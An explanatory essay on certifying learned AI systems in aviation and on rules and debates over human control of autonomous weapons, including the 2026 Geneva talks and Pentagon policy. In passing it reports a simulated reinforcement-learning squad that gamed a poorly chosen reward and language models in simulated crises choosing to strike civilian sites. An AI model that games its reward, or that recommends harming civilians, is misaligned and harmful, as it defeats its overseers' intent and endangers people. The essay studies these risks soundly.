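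## What aviation regulators accept as evidence

Aviation regulators base the amount of evidence they require for a system on what would happen if it failed. For airliners, engineers assign each possible failure to a hazard class, which determines how rare the failure must be. The class also determines a development assurance level, from A to E, which sets how thoroughly developers must check the software and electronics involved.

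| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
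| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, explains how the FAA applies these classes to the airliner version of ACAS X. The FAA classes a wrong advisory as hazardous, and also a missing or late one when there is a real threat. It classes a false advisory as major. Developers must therefore produce the software to level B. The FAA allows a higher probability of failure than usual for level B, because pilots can also look out for other aircraft and controllers keep aircraft apart.

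Choosing the class takes judgement, and applicants can get it wrong. Maggard reports that some still rated an unannounced loss of TCAS as minor or as having no safety effect. In a 2006 collision over Brazil, one crew had not realised that their transponder and TCAS were off.

### From requirement to code

Regulators ask developers to show that particular lines of code implement each requirement, that every line serves a requirement, and that tests exercise every line. They do not ask for a failure probability for the software itself. For example, TCAS must not tell a landing aircraft to climb or descend when it is below 900 feet. An inspector can find the lines that compare the altitude with 900, and testers can run them at 899 and 901 feet. For level B software, the tests must make every decision in the program come out both true and false.

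*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that machine learning breaks this chain. A network's behaviour comes from training data, and nobody can trace it to individual weights. If a network had learned the 900-foot rule, the rule would be spread across many weights that also affect its other behaviour, and no line would contain the number 900.

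Coverage tests also lose their value for neural networks. A single test of ordinary software usually leaves much of the code unused, so developers can see that they need to test more. In a neural network, every input passes through all the nodes, so one test can give 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

### Three billion hours

Flight testing cannot fill this gap for the most dangerous failures. Suppose failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per flight hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

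e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ.

If λ is one in a billion, T is about three billion hours. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would need 40 years to accumulate that many. A single failure would raise T to about 4.7 billion hours, and if engineers corrected the fault, they would have to start again because the software would be new.

The same formula gives 30 million hours for a hazardous failure and 300,000 for a major one. A hundred aircraft could complete 300,000 hours in a year by flying 3,000 hours each, so flight testing starts to be practical at about level C. Simulation and mathematical proof can cover far more cases, within the limits described earlier.

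### The approval of ACAS X

ACAS X is the nearest precedent for a learned system, because a computer rather than an engineer worked out which manoeuvre to advise in each situation. Katz and colleagues describe how it gained acceptance: its designers reported regularly to committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions, and outside groups often made their own evaluations. The designers spent 15 months alternately running simulations and adjusting the logic.

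A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States followed the 279 scripted encounters. Its purpose was to find out whether the alerts were acceptable in normal flying. It showed that the designers needed to change the alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic and adjust the tracking of other aircraft. It could not measure the collision rate, since even an aircraft that flew non-stop for nine months would log only about 6,600 hours.

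RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the resulting standard. It contains the logic as computer code, along with performance requirements and tests, so every manufacturer starts from the same logic. The FAA then issued an order, effective February 2020, on how manufacturers can get their equipment approved. Installation also needs approval for each type of aircraft. According to Maggard, the FAA had received no applications by September 2023. Once airlines use ACAS X, it will transmit a report every time it issues an advisory, which will help regulators find problems that the tests missed.

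This precedent suits some learned systems better than others. The ACAS X table is finite and fixed, and a manufacturer can compare its product with the published code. Engineers can check a network that imitates the table in much the same way, as Christensen and colleagues did with their safety nets. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no table to match, so its developers would need another way to show that its actions are right.

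### EASA's levels of AI

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI into four levels by its relationship to the person using it. At Level 0, software gathers or analyses information without any link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, as a learned version of TCAS would if the pilot still flew the manoeuvre. At Level 2, it acts by itself under human oversight, and at Level 3, it acts with little or no human intervention in real time. Levels 1, 2 and 3 roughly correspond to a person being in, on and out of the loop.

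These levels measure a system's independence, not its danger. A learned TCAS would be only Level 1, but the FAA's classification would require it to have level B software. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only where the learned part needs neither level A nor level B software. The learned part must also have been trained by offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers and stops learning before it enters service.

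The networks that Julian and colleagues trained to copy the ACAS Xu table would meet the condition about training, but probably not the one about assurance levels. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight program would fail on training as well, because it used reinforcement learning. (Armed forces approve their own aircraft under separate rules.)

### Learning assurance

In March 2024, EASA published guidance that sets out a partial substitute for the chain from requirement to code. The method, which EASA calls learning assurance, consists of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network also works on new inputs.

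The developer first states the operational design domain, the conditions under which the network is meant to work, and then shows that the training data represents those conditions. The developer tests the network on separate data, estimates how much worse it could perform on new inputs, and records which data and settings produced each version. The network must then stay fixed, and the developer must show that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. This last step matters because a different graphics processor turned some wins into losses in Pope and colleagues' simulated dogfights.

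Covering the operational design domain is hard even for a small network. If five variables describe an encounter and the developer divides each into ten ranges, there are 100,000 combinations, and some of the most dangerous may hardly ever occur in recorded traffic. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining the domain because EASA gives developers no further guidance on this.

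Developers of systems that choose actions need closed-loop tests as well as separate test data, because testing on separate data covers only one input at a time.

EASA also expects people to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery. In a 2026 paper, it warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests asking whether the role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The manual trim wheel on the Ethiopian 737 MAX would have failed that test, since the crew could not turn it at high speed. Explanations also have to fit the time available, because a pilot with seven seconds to decide can make little use of one that takes five seconds to read.

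### From guidance to rules

EASA already applies its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions, but general rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications that would bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, with supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in data without known answers. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's replies were still pending in September. A second proposal will set requirements for particular areas of aviation.

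On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. The extension includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. EASA describes the draft as exploration, so it is far from permission to fly such systems.

Reinforcement learning is difficult to fit into learning assurance because there is no set of right answers to check the policy against. The training data comes from a simulator and depends on what the policy does there. Developers would need to justify the simulator and the reward as carefully as they would a labelled dataset. In AGAMOTTO, a simulated squad scored well without killing an enemy or losing a soldier, which shows how a poorly chosen reward can spoil the result even when the learning works. For Level 3 systems, EASA also advises authorities to ask who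 remains responsible for the system's decisions.

### The joint industry standard

Regulators usually look to industry standards for detailed methods. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. It is writing a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the draft standard as it stood in August 2025. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control, but only systems trained by supervised learning that ends before use. Developers still have to assess the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is higher than level C. The draft leaves out human factors and information security, and the committee postponed reinforcement learning to a second edition.

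Reviewers in the first SAE ballot sent about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of publishing in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027, so a version that covers it is likely to come later.

Both regulators take part in the work but have reservations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rules. The FAA thought the draft put too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

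### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA works from individual applications towards general rules, following a 31-page strategy described in AIN's *FAA issues first artificial intelligence roadmap* (2024). The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will start with learned AI. It plans to use existing rules wherever they are adequate.

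One early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is only level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which settles such questions for a particular project. The case shows that a neural network can fit into the present system. But a poor altitude recommendation would mostly waste fuel, and the pilot has plenty of time to reject it, so the case is weak evidence that a network that must choose a manoeuvre in seconds could also fit.

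*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, expresses less confidence in existing rules. It considers uses such as collision avoidance and flight control, and recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. Congress has not made similar changes. AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* describes a bill that would, among other changes, make the FAA publish a plan for its issue paper process, but the bill has no provisions specific to AI.

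Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that developers may have to certify the same system twice if the FAA and EASA continue to differ. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight deck automation.

### Are the limits too strict?

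In simulation, the ACAS Xu neural networks did slightly better than the lookup table they were designed to replace, but Bak and Tran's search later found collisions that the networks caused. A regulator who had relied on the simulation results would have approved a system with serious faults. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

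Some people in the industry think regulators should pay less attention to how a system works inside. An interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it is a neural network. This is reasonable in principle, but it requires engineers to find out how the network will behave, which they cannot yet do reliably.

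Engineers might avoid this difficulty by adding a runtime guard, then certifying the guard to a high level and the network to a lower one. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not lower the level of a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system. A developer would presumably have to show that the guard catches every dangerous output.

Delay reduces safety, though the effect appears to be small for airliners. In the largest official simulations, ACAS X had 17 to 20 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. Worldwide, there is currently about one actual collision every nine years. If ACAS X reduced that rate by 20 per cent, eight years without it would mean about 0.2 additional collisions.

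Mid-air collisions are more common among light aircraft. Katz and colleagues put the US rate for general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying, at one per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jets. Suppose a learned system prevented half of these collisions but caused one new collision per 100 million hours. The total over 20 million hours would fall from 5 to 2.7, even though the system would cause collisions at ten times the rate that airliner rules allow for catastrophic failures. Regulators already accept some of this reasoning. They set looser targets for light aircraft, and the FAA's roadmap names experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain early experience.

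The calculation holds only if the system causes as few new collisions as assumed, and proving that by testing would take 300 million failure-free hours. The calculation also does not show that the system has to be a neural network. The limits on machine learning do not apply to written rules or computed tables, so a cheap version of ACAS X for light aircraft might prevent many of the same collisions.

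The limits matter more for detecting gliders and ultralights, many of which carry no transponder. An aircraft may need a camera to find them, and engineers can't easily write rules for recognising a distant glider in an image. A learned detector could pass the glider's position to a conventional table that chooses the manoeuvre. Regulators would then have to judge how often the detector misses a glider. This is easier to test than a whole policy because testers can compare the detector's output with the glider's known position.

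## Military rules and the dispute over human control

Aviation regulators publish the failure rates they will accept, but armed forces approve their own weapons and seldom give a figure. The US Department of Defense issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It also requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", without giving a number.

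The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Before the 2023 revision, the Washington research institute CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that US defence policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop". The revised text does not use it either.

### How the Pentagon reviews a weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

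The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. They also require a legal review and realistic tests that allow for an enemy's countermeasures. Before the second approval, testers must show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something unintended.

The directive requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those officials approved. This could matter a great deal for learned policies, since engineers sometimes changed the agents on the X-62A within hours. The directive does not specify how much retraining counts as a substantial difference.

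Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a given model. Another exemption covers systems that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or very heavy attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only materiel (equipment). Military aircraft are materiel, so this exemption appears to cover a system that can shoot down a crewed fighter.

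The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that an earlier Pentagon statement implied that either no weapon had ever needed the review or every weapon that did had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the review is in practice.

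### US policy in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known.

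The Pentagon had already changed its guidance on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a revision approved in April describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be current practice, but the directive does not require it.

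Congress may write some requirements into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's defence bill stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

Rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The survey covered officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches the responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the monitoring finding matters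 because the directive relies on monitoring to detect when a weapon needs new tests.

Türkiye, a NATO ally, takes a position close to the directive's. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, its delegation said references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the UN talks as a step towards a binding treaty.

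### The Geneva decision

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. The UN talks concern whether to add specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The chair of an expert group told a United Nations committee that the group had spent three years on possible elements of rules on autonomous weapons and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would bar states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for training and developing countermeasures. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues note that the group adopted this phrase in place of "meaningful human control", which states had never managed to define.

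The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

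In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of using the consensus rule to obstruct progress.

### What each side means by control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says people must keep control over the use of force and never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Many states and campaigners agree. The simplest version of this view is that a person must decide on each use of force.

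ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects, and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank or a missile is military by nature, whereas a bridge or a house becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Neither proposal would require an officer to approve every shot at an incoming missile.

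Supporters of advance judgement argue that people can exercise control before an attack by designing and testing the weapon, writing rules of engagement, and limiting where and how long it operates. The Pentagon's directive largely follows this approach. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN talks asked states whether "context-appropriate" control could include judgement exercised before a system selects a target.

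Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command as an alternative to meaningful human control, which they argue assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. Many Western forces say they practise mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve the goal. Hepworth and colleagues want people to command capable machines in a similar way. They draw on Australian military doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and exercises command by leading and making decisions.

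### Four missiles in 20 seconds

If four missiles are heading for a ship and the crew has 20 seconds to launch interceptors, an officer who needs seven seconds to approve each shot can approve only two. An officer who can select all four missiles as one group needs only one seven-second approval. The approval time needed therefore depends on whether "each use of force" means each shot or each attack. Under the directive, a system that fired only at groups an officer had selected would probably count as semi-autonomous.

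With advance judgement, the captain could allow automatic fire at anything approaching below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. The system could then engage all four missiles at once while the officer watched for mistakes. Meaningful human command would lead to much the same result, because an order to protect the ship leaves little doubt about what to do. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would not apply, because missiles have no one aboard.

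### An unidentified aircraft

The same system now detects an unidentified aircraft approaching at an altitude of 4,000 metres and a speed of 200 metres per second, and the crew again has 20 seconds to respond. The airliner that Vincennes shot down was flying at about the same height and speed.

Under the captain's limits, the aircraft is too high and too slow for automatic fire, so the system alerts the crew and waits. But a captain who feared attack by slower aircraft might have allowed fire at anything faster than 150 metres per second, at any height, and the system would then follow its instructions and shoot down an airliner. Narrow limits can also fail if the sensors are wrong, as when Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile.

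If a person must approve the shot, the ship does not fire while the crew is undecided. This protects an airliner, but the ship could be lost if the aircraft is hostile. Approval also does not guarantee a good decision, since the captain of Vincennes had several minutes and still shot down an airliner. An officer with 20 seconds could hardly check flight schedules and try to contact the pilot.

Meaningful human command is hardest to apply here. A good officer told to protect the ship without harming civilians might judge from the aircraft's behaviour that it was no threat and hold fire. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged the airliner that way in 1988. A machine would need some way to turn the same order into a decision about this aircraft. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that some principles of mission command apply to machines only in certain contexts. Their example is an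 imagined operation, which cannot show whether a real system would interpret an order correctly.

Their account of trust is still useful. Under Australian doctrine, trust depends on competence at the assigned task, so a commander could let the system fire at missiles but not at aircraft. But the commander would set that limit in advance. Until machines can reliably interpret a commander's intent, meaningful human command will often consist of such advance judgements.

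### Speed and dignity

The Pentagon's new targeting guidance suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The missile example supports this for defensive systems, because the attacker sets the deadline. The argument is much weaker when an armed force sets its own deadline, as in the reported 20-second checks in Gaza.

The argument from dignity is that an algorithm should never decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told KPBS that better technology cannot fix this problem and called it "a moral red line".

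Critics of a ban can reply that a person killed by an unguided shell wasn't considered individually either, and that victims have more reason to care about surviving than about who chose the target. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of a ban can answer that a gunner still decides to fire the shell and can refuse. The disagreement is about whether some decisions belong to people regardless of the results, so accuracy tests can't settle it.

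### Accountability

When people and software share a decision, it can become unclear who is to blame, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Courts can punish a commander but not a machine, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

Opponents of new rules reply that the law already places its obligations on states and individuals. In ThePrint, the chair of the UN talks called the accountability gaps "supposed" when summarising this dispute. Hinds agrees that the commander remains responsible for ensuring that force is lawful.

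Naming a responsible person is easier than making sure that person could have prevented the mistake. Hawley made a similar point about the officer whom an Army board wanted reprimanded after Patriot shot down an F/A-18. When people exercise judgement in advance, much of the responsibility should move to those who tested the weapon and set its limits. Armed forces would need to record who made those decisions and what they knew, or investigators may blame whoever was on watch.

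### Distinction and proportionality

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, a rule called distinction. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Proportionality is difficult to decide in advance because both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage can change. Suppose a commander authorises a weapon to destroy a radar vehicle parked in an empty field. Two hours later, the vehicle is beside a clinic with 30 people inside, and the air raid that the radar threatened has been cancelled. An attack that was lawful when the commander authorised it could now be unlawful, even if the weapon identifies the vehicle correctly. Cameras might detect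 the people, but they could not show that the raid had been cancelled.

Supporters of advance judgement can answer that commanders should authorise such weapons only where conditions are unlikely to change. A ten-minute authorisation over open sea is much easier to justify than a ten-hour one in a city. This answer works well for missile defence, where the target is military by nature and few civilians are likely to be nearby. It is much weaker for a weapon used against fighters among civilians, because whether a person may lawfully be attacked can depend on what that person is doing at the time.

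Human approval does not guarantee lawful decisions. A tired officer may overlook a clinic that software would have flagged. Software can help people apply the law without having the authority to attack. In Drinkall's simulated crises, however, general-purpose language models sometimes chose to strike civilian sites, so people would need to check their advice.

### When both sides automate

Human control becomes even harder when automated forces face each other. In December 2024, 166 states supported a UN resolution warning that autonomous weapons could cause miscalculation and escalation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

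Suppose each side's system counts the drones in the other side's latest launch and responds with 50% more. One side sends up four drones on a routine patrol, the other responds with six, and the first responds with nine. The tenth response would be about 230 drones. If each response took five seconds, the systems would reach that number in 50 seconds without either malfunctioning, before most leaders had heard of the first launch.

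If one side instead launched half as many drones as it saw, the number launched would fall to about one after ten responses, even if the other side kept its old rule. One side can therefore de-escalate an accidental exchange by itself. But the same restraint would leave it outnumbered in a real attack, so commanders may be reluctant to adopt it.

Real forces would not follow such simple rules, and the example does not show how likely escalation is. Drinkall's simulations provide weak evidence, because one model ran all six countries and the strikes became more harmful in later turns. But the study did not test whether the countries' reactions to one another caused the increase.

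The directive requires weapons to stop or ask an operator if they cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and it requires developers to test for unexpected behaviour. However, testers cannot run their system against an enemy's secret software. Another possible safeguard is a cap on how many weapons a system can launch before a person authorises more. In the example, a cap of ten would stop the exchange at the fourth launch.

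Stock exchanges interrupt sudden crashes by automatically pausing all their traders at once, but no authority can do the same to two hostile forces. The two sides could agree in peacetime to keep automated weapons apart or to pause after an unexplained clash, though each would have to trust the other to comply or be able to check.

### Companies that limit military use

AI companies can also restrict how armed forces use their products. Drinkall reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta removed bans on military use from their policies in 2024. Anthropic also worked with the Pentagon, but in early 2026 it refused to let its Claude models be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company. A US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline carried by C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous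 warfare* (2026).

The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's objection into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that US forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

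The government has a strong case against a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle. It can also argue that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the country fights. A contract that rules out certain uses from the start is less dangerous, because commanders can plan around the limit. Developers may know better than their customers where a model is unreliable. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, but a government that punishes suppliers for stating limits may hear less about their models' weaknesses.

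Limits set by companies are a weak substitute for public rules. The Pentagon also has contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so one company's refusal may only change who supplies the model. A refusal also wouldn't affect weapons such as Patriot, which fired automatically long before large language models existed.
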